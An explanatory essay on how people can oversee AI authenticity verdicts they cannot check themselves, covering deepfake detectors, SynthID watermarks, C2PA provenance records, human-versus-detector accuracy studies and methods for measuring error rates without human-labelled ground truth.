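# Overseeing AI Authenticity Verdicts That People Cannot Check Themselves

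## What it means to rely on a machine's verdict about authenticity

An authenticity verdict is a machine's classification of an item as genuine, altered, AI-made, or from a given source. The item may be a photograph, a voice recording, a medical scan or a piece of writing. Many verdicts rest on signals that people cannot see or hear, so anyone who acts on one of these relies on a measurement they cannot repeat with their own senses.

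On October 7, 2026, Google opened SynthID.com, a website where anyone can upload an image, video or audio file to check whether it carries SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their output. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026), a report on the launch for the technology site Gizmodo, showed a picture made by Google's AI model Gemini of Donald Trump and the Texas attorney general Ken Paxton on a golf course, with the McDonald's mascot Grimace between them. The scene has some basis in fact, since the two men are allies and Trump appeared in a commercial with Grimace in 2002.

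Suppose a reader uploads this picture and the site reports a watermark. The reader cannot see the watermark, even by zooming in. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports Google's statement that the portal can highlight the marked parts of a picture, but the highlighting comes from the same software, so it does not independently confirm the verdict. Searching for other photographs of the outing or studying the shadows on the grass could help settle whether the scene took place, but not whether the picture contains a watermark.

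### How a detector reaches a verdict

A detector is a trained model that infers from traces in an item whether someone generated or altered it. Its developers collect images whose origin they know, some from cameras and some from generators, and adjust the model until the two groups get different scores. For a new image, the model computes a single number, the score $s$. The software returns "fake" if $s$ is above a threshold $t$ that the developers choose, and "genuine" otherwise. All seven deep-learning detectors tested in *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues, 2025) work this way, with the threshold at zero. Other detectors produce scores between 0 and 1, and their developers usually set the threshold at 0.5, with little justification. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) points out that 0.5 is a poor choice when the scores are not centered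 there, or when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other.

There are two kinds of mistake, and both compare the verdict with ground truth, the fact of the matter about the item, whether or not anyone knows it. A false positive is a genuine item that the machine calls fake. A false negative is a fake that it calls genuine. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) gives figures for a detector named SaySee on 24 sets of test images. Scaled to 1,000 images of each kind, they come out like this:

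| Ground truth | Verdict "fake" | Verdict "genuine" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 AI-generated images | 889 | 111 false negatives |
| 1,000 genuine images | 15 false positives | 985 |

Sensitivity is the share of fakes that the machine catches, here 88.9%. Machine-learning papers call it recall or the true positive rate. Specificity is the share of genuine items that the machine passes, here 98.5%. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags as fake, here 1.5%.

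SaySee then set the threshold another way, at the score that 95% of a reference collection of real photographs, including some from social platforms, fall below. Sensitivity rose to 91.3% and the false-positive rate to 4.1%. In the terms of the table, the detector caught 24 more fakes and wrongly flagged 26 more genuine images. It was no better at telling the two apart, because changing the threshold doesn't change how the detector ranks the images. Whether the trade is worth making depends on the use. A newsroom or a fraud desk may accept extra false alarms to catch more fakes, while someone who attributes art may want almost none, since each one labels a person's own work as synthetic.

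So a reader who is told only that something is "fake" also needs to know the detector's false-positive rate. *IdeaLens* (2026), which describes a detector of AI ideas in long-form writing, argues that a threshold means little without that rate. It sets its threshold at the score that 1% of 80,000 human-written documents exceed, and sets none where it would expect fewer than 25 false positives to base it on. It does not assume that the rate holds for other kinds of text, so it measures the rate again on each new collection. The SaySee figures support this caution, since the threshold that gave 4.1% false positives overall gave 7.6% on the images gathered "in the wild".

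Ordinary handling of an image file can make detectors much less reliable. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) tested 35 detectors on images that they had blurred, recompressed, resized or otherwise processed, often several times. Even mild processing sharply reduced performance, mostly because the detectors began to flag real images as fake. On the hardest processed set, the best conventional detector without extra training reached an ROC-AUC of 0.550, which means that a randomly chosen fake had a 55% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen real image. Random guessing would give 50%. When the scores are this close to chance, no threshold can reliably separate fakes from real images.

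### How a watermark reader works, and what it covers

A watermark reader looks for a hidden mark that a generator deliberately put into its own output. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system for images, which uses two neural networks. The encoder changes the pixels of a finished picture very slightly, and the decoder scores any picture for the presence of those changes. During training, the engineers crop, compress and rotate the pictures so that the decoder learns to find the mark after everyday handling. The mark can also carry a short message. In the version that Google offers to partners, 136 bits fit into an image of 512 by 512 pixels, and such messages can distinguish one customer's output from another's.

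The decoder's score needs a threshold too. Gowal and colleagues set it with known-answer items, pictures whose ground truth they know because they either added the mark or left it out. Take $n$ unmarked pictures, and let $k$ be the number of them that score at least as high as the new picture. Then

$$\rho_0 = \frac{1+k}{n+1}$$

measures how unusual the new picture would be if it had no mark. With 9,999 unmarked pictures, none of which scores as high, $\rho_0$ is one in ten thousand. A reader that reports a watermark only when $\rho_0$ is at most 0.001 will wrongly flag no more than about one unmarked picture in a thousand, provided that new unmarked pictures resemble those in the calibration set. The same calculation on marked pictures guards against missed marks, and the developers can limit both kinds of error at once if they let the reader abstain on pictures in between.

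The proviso about resemblance matters in practice, and so does the size of the calibration set. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) reports on several research watermarks, most of which had thresholds set from 100 unmarked images, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. On 500 new images, five of the schemes flagged between 1.7% and 3.4%. A 1% rate on 100 images amounts to one false positive, far fewer than the 25 that the IdeaLens developers ask for.

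A detector can in principle judge a picture from any source. A watermark reader covers only generators whose makers take part, but a positive result also indicates a source. Gowal and colleagues insist that these are different tasks, and they regard detectors as generally less reliable. They are not neutral, because they built a watermark themselves, but the distinction is valid regardless.

SynthID.com's coverage therefore depends on which companies have joined. Kohli (2026) announced the site in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* and promised that it would cover Google's AI and tools from industry partners. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists these partners as OpenAI, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple to follow soon. The older tools cover less. Simons notes that the Gemini app finds only the marks of Google's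 own tools, and OpenAI's checking site finds only those of OpenAI's. Kohli and Richardson (2025) report in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that Google had watermarked more than 20 billion items by November 2025.

A missing SynthID mark does not prove that a picture is genuine, because much AI-made media still carries no detectable mark. Novak made a second golf picture with Grok, a model from a company that is not a partner, and SynthID.com returned the result "unlikely that this media was made with AI from a SynthID partner". The result was correct, even though the picture was fake. The site also cannot find marks in media that a partner's tools made before the partner adopted SynthID. OpenAI says on its help page that some of its products and export formats carry no signal, and that cropping, compression or noise can degrade a watermark.

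A positive result also shows less than it seems to. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a detected watermark means that Google's models created or edited all or part of the item. A real holiday photograph could therefore test positive if someone had used a Google tool to erase a stranger from it. OpenAI cautions that a signal from its tools does not show that the content is accurate or in its proper context, or who made it. In the golf picture, the watermark would show that a Google model created or edited at least part of the image, but not whether Trump and Paxton were ever on that course. Gemini itself erred on this point when it described an "original photograph" that Novak could not find.

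### How signed provenance records differ

A provenance record is a signed statement about a file's history that travels with the file. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its records Content Credentials. When a camera or editing program that supports the standard saves a picture, it records assertions such as when the picture was created, how it was edited and whether AI was used. It adds a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the content, which changes if anyone alters even one pixel. Then it signs the assertions and the hash with a private key. To verify the record, software recomputes the hash, checks the signature against the matching public key, and looks up the signer on a list of trusted ones.

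The hash either matches or it doesn't, with no score or threshold involved. Because the standard is open, a skeptical reader can repeat the check in a program written by someone else. SynthID's decoder doesn't allow this kind of independent check. Gowal and colleagues explain that wider access to the decoder helps attackers, so the secrecy that protects the watermark also prevents outsiders from examining the decoder.

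According to C2PA's own explainer, a valid record shows who signed the assertions and that nobody has tampered with them since, but not whether the content is true. A camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a screen. An invalid record does not prove tampering either, since Google lists unsupported versions and software bugs as other possible causes. Records are also easy to remove. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that a screenshot is enough, which is why OpenAI's images carry both a signed record, which holds more detail, and a SynthID watermark, which survives more handling.

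Forensic researchers tend to call watermarks and signed records "active" methods, because someone has to prepare the item in advance, and detectors "passive" methods. *Don't Guess, Escalate* (2025) proposes software that combines both kinds and gives no verdict when its uncertainty is high.

### Why a person cannot check

The person cannot see the watermark in the golf picture, even with training or patience, because engineers designed it to be imperceptible. For most candidate versions of the SynthID watermark, Gowal and colleagues put original and marked pictures side by side and tried to pick out the marked one themselves. They aimed to score within ten percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing, even though they could zoom in and had learned what the marks of particular versions looked like. A more visible mark would have been easier to detect and harder to remove, but it would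 have spoiled the pictures.

The traces that detectors use, by contrast, are unintended statistical leftovers, too faint or too spread out for people to notice. *Chroma Clues* (Uhlenbrock, Cozzolino and Riess, 2026) attributes one of them to the way developers train image generators. Many generators are trained using LPIPS, a measure that imitates human judgments of how similar two pictures look. When Uhlenbrock and colleagues added noise to the brightness or color of copies of a photograph, LPIPS responded far more strongly to the brightness noise. Training on such a measure therefore does little to correct slight errors in a generator's color statistics, and software can find these errors in the output even though people overlook them.

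An expert with instruments can get further here than with a watermark. Uhlenbrock and colleagues devised color transformations that make the generated part of an edited photograph show a visibly different noise pattern from the rest. But an expert who sees a trace has not checked a particular detector's verdict, because the detector may depend on something else. The best-known trace of generated images is a set of regular peaks in their frequency spectrum, which comes from how generators enlarge an image in their last stages. Mandelli and colleagues erased these peaks from synthetic images and ran the detectors again. Of the five detectors that had performed well enough to compare, only one lost a large part of its detections. What the others depend on is unclear, but it could include accidental features of their training data, such as a difference in compression between the real and fake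 examples.

Sometimes people could check a verdict themselves if they had more skill or time. Google's help page suggests looking for garbled text, odd hands and inconsistent shadows, searching for earlier copies of the image and reading the file's metadata. A specialist can test whether reflections obey perspective. People can do all this for one picture, but they can't do it for a platform's daily uploads. Gowal and colleagues expect watermark decoders eventually to run on most of the content that people share on the web. Visible clues are also getting scarcer, and Uhlenbrock and colleagues expect them to fade because the makers of image generators want to remove any flaw that viewers can spot. If so, only software will be able to expose a growing share of the fakes that a patient expert could have caught a few years ago.

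### Checking the verdict, checking the machine, or neither

Checking a single verdict requires establishing the truth about that item without relying on the machine. The machine's overall accuracy can be measured by giving it many items with known answers and counting its mistakes, even if the tester can't see any signs of AI generation. Novak did this on a very small scale with two golf pictures, knowing what they were from having made them with Gemini and Grok. Two pictures are too few to estimate an error rate. Two thousand would be enough, but the estimate would not show which later verdicts were wrong.

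A person who does neither is trusting the machine, or trusting someone else who has tested it. Trusting a tester can be perfectly reasonable, but it depends on what they tested. Gowal and colleagues, for example, published experimental results for SynthID-O, the variant for partners, and not for the version that runs in Google's own products.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dependency trap" in scalable oversight, the research on how an overseer can supervise a more capable system. People want machines most where human judgment is weak or hard to obtain, yet confidence that the machines stay reliable there seems to require human judgment. The same trap applies to authenticity verdicts. People need a detector because they cannot see which pictures are fake, but that also seems to leave them no way to grade the detector.

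When people can't check a machine's authenticity verdicts themselves, they can partly assess its reliability by testing it on items whose answers are already known. The labels on these items come from how they were made, so they don't depend on anyone's ability to spot a fake. People still have to judge whether the test items resemble those that will arrive in practice. This is hard because collections of known fakes leave out any forgery good enough that nobody has ever recognized it.

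Putting a person next to the machine does not amount to a check either. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people who could consult a language model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. This pattern suggests that some of the gain came from people answering when they knew and otherwise accepting what the model said. A team can score well this way without anyone evaluating the model's answers. Where the signal is invisible to people, they never know the answer themselves, so someone following this habit would always accept the machine's verdict.

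## Finding out whether people can check the verdict

To test whether a careful reviewer would catch a machine's mistakes, an organization can give people items with known answers and count how often they are right. Some organizations instead assume that a careful reviewer would catch the mistakes, or that nobody could. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies that tested people this way on deepfakes, media in which AI imitates a person's face or voice. People did better than software in some of the studies and worse in others.

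Much of this variation comes from how researchers set up and score the tests. Somoray and colleagues describe one experiment in which a participant who was 82% confident and correct scored 0.82, so of two people who were always right, the less confident one would look less accurate. The choice of clips matters even more. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, cite a study in which people recognized 71% of "easy" deepfake videos but only 25% of "very difficult" ones. According to *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?*, people also get worse at spotting deepfakes when the faces are upside down or partly hidden. There is hardly any evidence for some media. Only one of the 30 papers in the review, which covers work up to December 2023, tested people on audio alone.

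So a general figure for "human accuracy" is of little use in deciding whether a particular reviewer can check a particular kind of verdict.

### Still faces and video

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues showed 2,203 students at the University of Florida 200 faces each. Half were photographs from Flickr, and half came from StyleGAN2, an image generator from NVIDIA. The researchers had discarded generated faces with visible flaws. Students had to look at each face for at least three seconds before rating it from 1 (fake) to 10 (real).

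The ratings barely separated real images from generated ones. The average ROC-AUC was 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5, and when the researchers converted the ratings into yes-or-no answers, 49% were right. A neural network for detecting generated images got 97% right, and a second program, which examines an image's frequency spectrum, got 79%.

For video, by contrast, people did better than the detectors. A group of 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second clips of people talking, half of them deepfakes, and got 63% right, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.67. The two video detectors scored 49% and 39%. The table shows the answers of the students and of the better detector in each test.

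| Material | Who answered | Fakes called fake | Genuine items called fake | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still faces | Students | 31% | 33% | 0.9 |
| Still faces | Detector | 97% | 3% | 32 |
| Video | Students | 50% | 25% | 2.0 |
| Video | Detector | 83% | 86% | 1.0 |

The last column is the likelihood ratio of the answer "fake", which is how many times more probable that answer is for a fake item than for a genuine one. A ratio of 1 means the answer carries no information. The students called about a third of the faces fake, both among the fake faces and among the genuine ones. The video detector caught 83% of the deepfakes but also flagged 86% of the genuine clips.

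The experiment can't show that machines are good at pictures and people are good at video, because the fit between detector and material changed along with the medium. The researchers chose image detectors known to find the traces of generators like StyleGAN2, while their video detectors had never trained on the collection that supplied the clips. The people's task changed as well, from judging wholly invented faces to judging manipulated recordings of real people. In the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans*, co-author Brian Cahill suggests that video gives the brain more cues. That is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate which cues the students used.

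The averages also hide differences between individuals. On the still faces, individual ROC-AUCs ranged from 0.31 to 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Guessing on 200 faces would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.04, so some of the students were probably noticing some difference between the real and fake faces. Nothing the researchers measured, including analytical thinking and digital skills, predicted which students these were. For video, analytical thinkers, heavy users of technology and people in a less cheerful mood did slightly better, but all the measured traits together explained only about 10% of the variation, so an employer could not use a questionnaire like this one to pick good reviewers.

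### Phone footage, and what combining people and detectors gains

In early 2025 a US judge asked researchers at Northwestern University to make a deepfake of him chopping wood. They swapped other people's faces onto his in a video he had sent, and the detectors they tried missed the fakes. The camera moved a lot, and the judge's face was often small or partly hidden. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) followed this up by comparing 200 people with 95 detectors.

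The researchers used two collections of 1,000 videos, each half genuine and half fake. DF40 is an existing benchmark built from YouTube videos, most of which clearly show faces turned to the camera. For the other, CharadesDF, volunteers filmed themselves at home doing things like drinking coffee or opening a closet, and the researchers made face swaps of these recordings with publicly available tools. One hundred people judged each collection. Each person rated 60 videos on a five-point scale from "definitely authentic" to "definitely a deepfake". The researchers trained each of 32 detector designs on up to three datasets.

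They then combined the judgments. If $p_{j,v}$ is judge $j$'s score for video $v$, from 0 for surely real to 1 for surely fake, the group's score is the weighted average

$$p_v = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, p_{j,v}}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where the weight $w_j$ is that judge's accuracy on all the other videos that they rated. The researchers did this separately for people and for detectors, and took the plain average of the two group scores as the joint verdict.

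| Accuracy | DF40 | Phone video |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.743 | 0.784 |
| Average detector | 0.610 | 0.537 |
| People combined | 0.890 | 0.928 |
| Detectors combined | 0.869 | 0.607 |
| People and detectors combined | 0.941 | 0.924 |

On phone video, the average person scored 0.784 and the average detector 0.537, close to chance. A buyer would choose a better detector than average, which matters on DF40 because the detectors' scores varied widely (a standard deviation of 0.143) and the best probably beat the average person comfortably. On phone video the standard deviation was only 0.043, so even a detector two standard deviations above the mean would score about 0.62, still below the average person.

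Most of the gain in the table comes from combining people's scores. Each video had about six human raters on average, and their combined score was 14 to 15 percentage points more accurate than one person's. Adding the detectors raised accuracy by another five points on DF40 but didn't improve it on phone video, where accuracy was 0.924 with the detectors and 0.928 without them. The researchers did not test one reviewer working with one detector, which is the arrangement most workplaces have in mind.

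Postiglione and colleagues put more weight on confident errors, meaning scores more than 0.7 away from the truth. Individual people made them on 17% to 19% of videos and individual detectors on 28% to 32%, while the joint verdict had none. This is partly because the joint error is the average of the two groups' errors, so it can exceed 0.7 only if both groups are off by more than 0.4 on the same video.

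The researchers also point out that no video produced a confident error in both groups, and they describe the failures as complementary. The counts are too small to be strong evidence of this. On DF40, the human group made 19 confident errors and the detector group made one. On phone video, the human group made eight and the detector group made seven. If the two groups erred independently, the expected overlap would be less than a tenth of a video in each collection, so finding none is unsurprising.

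There is better evidence that people and detectors err in opposite directions. People made 27 confident errors, 22 of which were deepfakes they took for real, while all eight of the detectors' confident errors were genuine videos they flagged as fake. The Florida clips showed the same pattern, and detectors also leaned toward false positives in the REALIS tests. A reviewer who rechecks flagged items may therefore clear some genuine ones, but is less likely to find the convincing fakes a detector has missed.

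Video conditions affected people and detectors differently. On DF40, people's accuracy rose from about 67% when the face was small to 87% when it was large, while the detectors' accuracy rose only from 61% to 69%. Noise and color balance mainly affected the detectors.

People also had some sense of when they were right. On phone video, their average confidence was 0.90 for correct answers and 0.77 for wrong ones, compared with 0.82 and 0.80 for the detectors. But how well people did had no relation to their familiarity with deepfakes or to what they said beforehand about their ability to spot them. So it is worth recording a reviewer's doubt about a particular clip, but not their general confidence in their ability.

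All these participants knew that they were looking for fakes. Few people who handle images at work are in that position.

### Experts, with and without a warning

A study of fake X-rays shows how much a warning can matter. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes the experiment, led by Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. Seventeen radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them authentic. The X-rays were in two sets, one with fakes of various body parts made with ChatGPT and the other with fake chest X-rays from RoentGen, which Stanford researchers built to generate such images.

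The radiologists did not yet know what the study was about when they ranked the technical quality of the ChatGPT set. When asked afterward whether they had noticed anything unusual, only seven of the 17 (41%) mentioned AI-generated images. After the researchers told them that some of the images were synthetic, they sorted real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%.

The two percentages measure different things, since the first counts radiologists and the second counts correct answers. Still, more than half of these specialists looked through a set with many fakes without remarking on them, although most could identify a good share when asked to. A hospital that relies on its radiologists to catch a forged scan during ordinary work is relying on them to notice it without being asked to look.

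Individual accuracy ranged from 58% to 92% on the ChatGPT images and from 62% to 78% on the RoentGen images. Years of experience, which ranged from 0 to 40, did not correlate with accuracy. With only 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it provides no evidence that seniority qualifies someone for this task. Musculoskeletal radiologists did significantly better than the other radiologists. Tordjman describes the fakes as looking too perfect, with overly smooth bones and unnaturally straight spines, which may explain why radiologists who specialize in bones were better at spotting them.

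The AI models in this study were no more reliable than the people. Four general models, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, scored between 57% and 85% on the ChatGPT images and between 52% and 89% on the others. GPT-4o did not recognize all of the fakes in the first set, even though it had generated them. These models are chatbots from 2024 and 2025, not purpose-built detectors, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best software could do with the same X-rays.

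### A signal that experts cannot see

The radiologists in Tordjman's study could at least use smooth bones as a clue. The clearest case of a model detecting something that experts cannot see involves patients' race, not forgery. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained ordinary image models to predict from a chest X-ray whether the patient identified as Asian, Black or White. The models reached ROC-AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98 on X-rays from datasets not used in their training.

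To find out where the information was, the researchers degraded the images in several ways. When a filter kept only coarse shapes, the models kept working until the pictures were badly blurred. When another kept only fine texture, they still worked on images so degraded that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Shrinking the pictures to 160 by 160 pixels left the ROC-AUC above 0.95, and the models did better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels. Adding noise lowered the ROC-AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

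The information about race was also spread across the image. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, divided each X-ray into nine squares. With any one square blanked out, the ROC-AUC for telling White patients from others was still 0.90 or 0.91. Models given only one square scored between 0.60 and 0.88, depending on the square.

The obvious explanations mostly failed. If the models were detecting body build, for example, body build alone should predict race about as well as the X-ray does. Gichoya and colleagues found that body-mass index alone gave a ROC-AUC of 0.55 and that the recorded diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. Dimming the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density hardly affected the models. But when the researchers trained a model on data with the same mix of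 diseases in each group, its ROC-AUC was 0.75, so disease may be part of the explanation.

Later work suggests that the models pick up on how hospitals take the X-rays. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, summarize two of these findings. Burns and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model can identify race from only a count of how many pixels have each shade of gray, with no information about shapes. Lotter showed in 2024 that technical settings, including the position from which the X-ray is taken, contribute a lot. *RadDiff* (2026) goes further and attributes the models' success largely to such non-biological factors.

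Local procedure alone does not easily explain this, because Gichoya and colleagues had found that race could still be predicted when all the images came from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. Removing the signal has also proved difficult. Sutariya and Petersen measured how well race could be predicted from the internal features of models they had trained to diagnose disease. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs lowered the ROC-AUC for predicting race from 0.623 to 0.593 on outside data, with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy, but made no difference on data from the original source.

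The claim that radiologists cannot see race in an X-ray was at first untested, and Gichoya and colleagues called it a widely held but tacit belief. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* with three board-certified radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging. The radiologists independently judged the sex, age and race of patients from 480 chest X-rays, balanced across these groups. They did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than guessing on race. A simple classifier using the internal features of a model that had never trained on race labels picked out Black patients with a ROC-AUC of 0.78. The radiologists had no practice or feedback, so people might be able to learn the task, but the test shows that ordinary expertise doesn't include it.

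The researchers could still check the models' predictions without seeing the signal themselves, because the datasets recorded each patient's self-reported race. They compared the predictions with these records, which served as the reference standard, the best available way to establish ground truth. Self-reported race was a good standard because the researchers defined race as a social category, not a biological one, and patients' own reports are close to that. Making the comparison required no medical training. Banerjee and colleagues warn that without such records, a model could use race to misdiagnose every Black patient, and radiologists looking at the same images would not notice.

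The same applies to a watermark or a faint trace of AI generation. People who know how an item was made can grade the AI's verdict without perceiving anything in the item. Without that knowledge, they have to rely on their own eyes and ears, so it matters whether they can see or hear the watermark or trace.

### Testing a reviewer

Before an organization counts a reviewer's opinion as a check on the machine, it should test that reviewer on items already known to be real or fake. The items should resemble the real work in medium, file quality and time per item, and half of them should be fakes. The reviewer must not see the machine's verdict during the test, because people tend to rely on a verdict once they have seen it. If the job is to notice fakes without being warned about them, the test should begin as Tordjman's did, with fakes hidden in an ordinary task.

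The first step is to compare a reviewer's score with chance. On 100 items, half of them fake, someone who guesses will get 59 or more right about 4% of the time, so 59 is a reasonable pass mark. A reviewer whose true accuracy is 63%, the Florida average for video, would reach it about four times in five. But if 25 people all guess on the test, one can be expected to pass, so anyone who passes should repeat it with new items. It also helps to count missed fakes separately from genuine items called fake, since a reviewer who misses most fakes but rarely calls a genuine item fake is useful only for some jobs.

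The second comparison is between the reviewer and the machine on the same items. A reviewer who is right 63% of the time can still improve on a machine that is right 97% of the time if they can recognize some of its mistakes. A direct test of this starts by running the machine on a large pool of known-answer items and collecting those it calls fake. The reviewer then sees an equal mix of real fakes and false positives from that collection. If they can't tell the two apart, their agreement with a "fake" verdict adds no evidence that it is correct, however well they did on the first test. The same procedure works for items that the machine calls genuine.

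If the machine rarely makes mistakes, collecting enough of them for a test takes many items. The SaySee detector, for example, wrongly flagged 1.5% of genuine images at its first threshold, so finding 50 false positives would take about 3,300 genuine images. The machine can process these quickly, and the reviewer sees only the 100 used in the test.

A reviewer who does no better than chance on the second test cannot provide evidence about whether the machine's verdict is right, so their signature should not appear in the file as confirmation. They may still be able to find out where an item came from or whether the event took place. A reviewer who passes has shown only that they can judge one medium and one generation of fakes. For example, a radiologist who has learned to spot fakes by their overly smooth bones needs a new test as soon as generators can produce images with rougher bones.

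## Measuring a machine's error rate when people cannot label the test cases

When nobody can recognize a fake by examining it, the correct answers for a test have to come from another source. This reference standard can be knowledge of how the item was made, records of its history, later events, or a different kind of physical evidence. All of these take time or money to obtain, and all can mislead.

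### Where the answers come from

Testers can be most certain of the correct answers when they make the test items themselves. For a study of firearms examiners, FBI staff test-fired 28,250 rounds from handguns they had on record. In *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1*, Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021) describe putting a barcode on every bullet and cartridge case and linking it to the gun's serial number. When an examiner's answer was wrong, the researchers scanned the items again to rule out a mix-up.

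Making items for a test takes a lot of labor, and clerical mistakes still happen. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) reports that a file-naming error in a recent fingerprint study put one print into the wrong kind of pair. The researchers corrected their counts. One wrong label among some 150 pairs is an error of 0.7%, more than three times the study's 0.2% rate of false matches. A test of a very accurate machine therefore needs labels that are more accurate than the machine. Purpose-made items also contain only what their makers thought of. Postiglione and colleagues made the fakes in their phone videos with five face-swapping models, and a detector's score on them may not hold for fakes made with another model.

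Records of an item's history can show whether AI was used to make it, even when the item wasn't made for a test. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They accepted an image as AI-made only if a creator's admission, an original photograph, a generator's visible mark or a published investigation tied AI to that particular image. They relied on photographers' credits and archives for the genuine photographs. This work is slow because a reporter may need days to find the original of an edited picture. The researchers could link only 20 edits to their originals.

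A collection like WildAIGC-Bench misses the fakes that nobody has exposed, and its labels can depend on the machines it is meant to test. Some of its evidence comes from fact-checkers who had found an invisible watermark, so testing a watermark reader on those images would partly compare the reader with itself.

Medical studies often use later outcomes to measure a model's errors. When a model flags a mammogram, a biopsy can show whether the patient has cancer. Patients whose scans the model passes don't usually have a biopsy, so its misses are found only if a cancer appears later, such as between screenings. Collecting these cases takes years of follow-up, and the measured sensitivity can still be too high. Suppose that 10 patients have cancer, the model flags eight, and only one of the other two receives a diagnosis during the follow-up. The measured sensitivity is then 8 out of 9, or 89%,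 when the true figure is 80%. The measured figure can also be too low, because a tumor that began to grow after the scan may count as a miss. Authenticity verdicts have the same problem of undetected misses when people investigate only the items that a machine flags.

Independent physical evidence can settle a case without using the original signal. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by President Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), gives an example from the FBI. FBI examiners had compared hairs under a microscope in criminal cases and declared some of them a match. DNA tests later showed that in 11% of these declared matches, the hairs came from different people. Such tests need a usable sample and a laboratory that doesn't mix samples up. The 11% is the share of declared matches that were wrong. It is not the rate at which examiners match hairs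 from different people, which can't be calculated without the pairs they didn't match.

### Why expert agreement is a poor substitute

Test makers who have none of these answers often ask experts to label the items. Suppose the experts' labels are wrong on a share $e$ of the items, the machine is wrong on a share $m$, and the two make their mistakes independently. On a real-or-fake question, the machine agrees with the labels when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

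$$A = (1-m)(1-e) + me.$$

If the experts are wrong 10% of the time, a perfect machine scores 90%, while a machine that copies all their verdicts, including the mistakes, scores 100%. The test therefore can't show that a machine is better than the experts, and it gives a higher score to a machine that makes the same mistakes they do. If the experts can't see the signal and are guessing, $e$ is 0.5 and $A$ is 0.5 whatever the machine does.

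Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, faced this problem when labeling a collection of suspicious videos, recordings and images from 2024. Their seven labelers first looked for original sources and fact-checks, then for visible or audible signs of AI. When sources didn't settle whether a recording was real, they labeled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the labels depend partly on the detectors, and they think it probably explains why commercial audio detectors did so well on the test.

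When the team leader rechecked a tenth of the items, the labels differed on 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of recordings and 9% of images, mostly because one person had chosen "unknown". These figures do not show that human analysts are at least 90% accurate, as Chandra and colleagues infer. When one labeler says "real" and the other says "fake", at least one is wrong, so disagreement sets a minimum for their errors, but it sets no maximum because both labelers may accept an excellent fake as real.

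### Black-box studies

Forensic scientists have argued for more than a decade about how to measure error without relying on the experts' own opinion. Their main tool is the black-box study, in which examiners compare items whose source the researchers know, and the researchers record only the answers. This design suits software just as well. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, explains that the design lumps education, experience, technology and procedure together and looks only at the resulting answers.

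PCAST used such studies to evaluate methods that depend on human judgment. It argued that experience, certification and consensus among practitioners cannot replace a measured error rate, and that an expert whose method has a false-positive (wrong match) rate of 1 in 50 should not imply greater accuracy in court. Fingerprint comparison passed. A 2011 study by the FBI and Noblis, a scientific nonprofit, had found 0.1% false positives and 7.5% false negatives. As the Federalist Society's *White House Science Squad Blasts Forensics* recounts, PCAST still warned that false matches could be as common as 1 in 306 on the FBI's data, or 1 in 18 on another crime laboratory's data, both cautious upper limits. Bitemark analysis failed, with false-positive rates typically above 10%.

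Firearms comparison fell short because PCAST found only one suitably designed study and wanted a second. Many of the other studies used a closed set, in which the gun that fired each bullet is always among the candidates, so an examiner can pick the closest match. According to an addendum by PCAST (2017), such designs had understated false positives and inconclusive answers more than a hundredfold. A test of a detector has the same flaw if it always pairs a real picture with its fake version and the detector only has to pick which is which.

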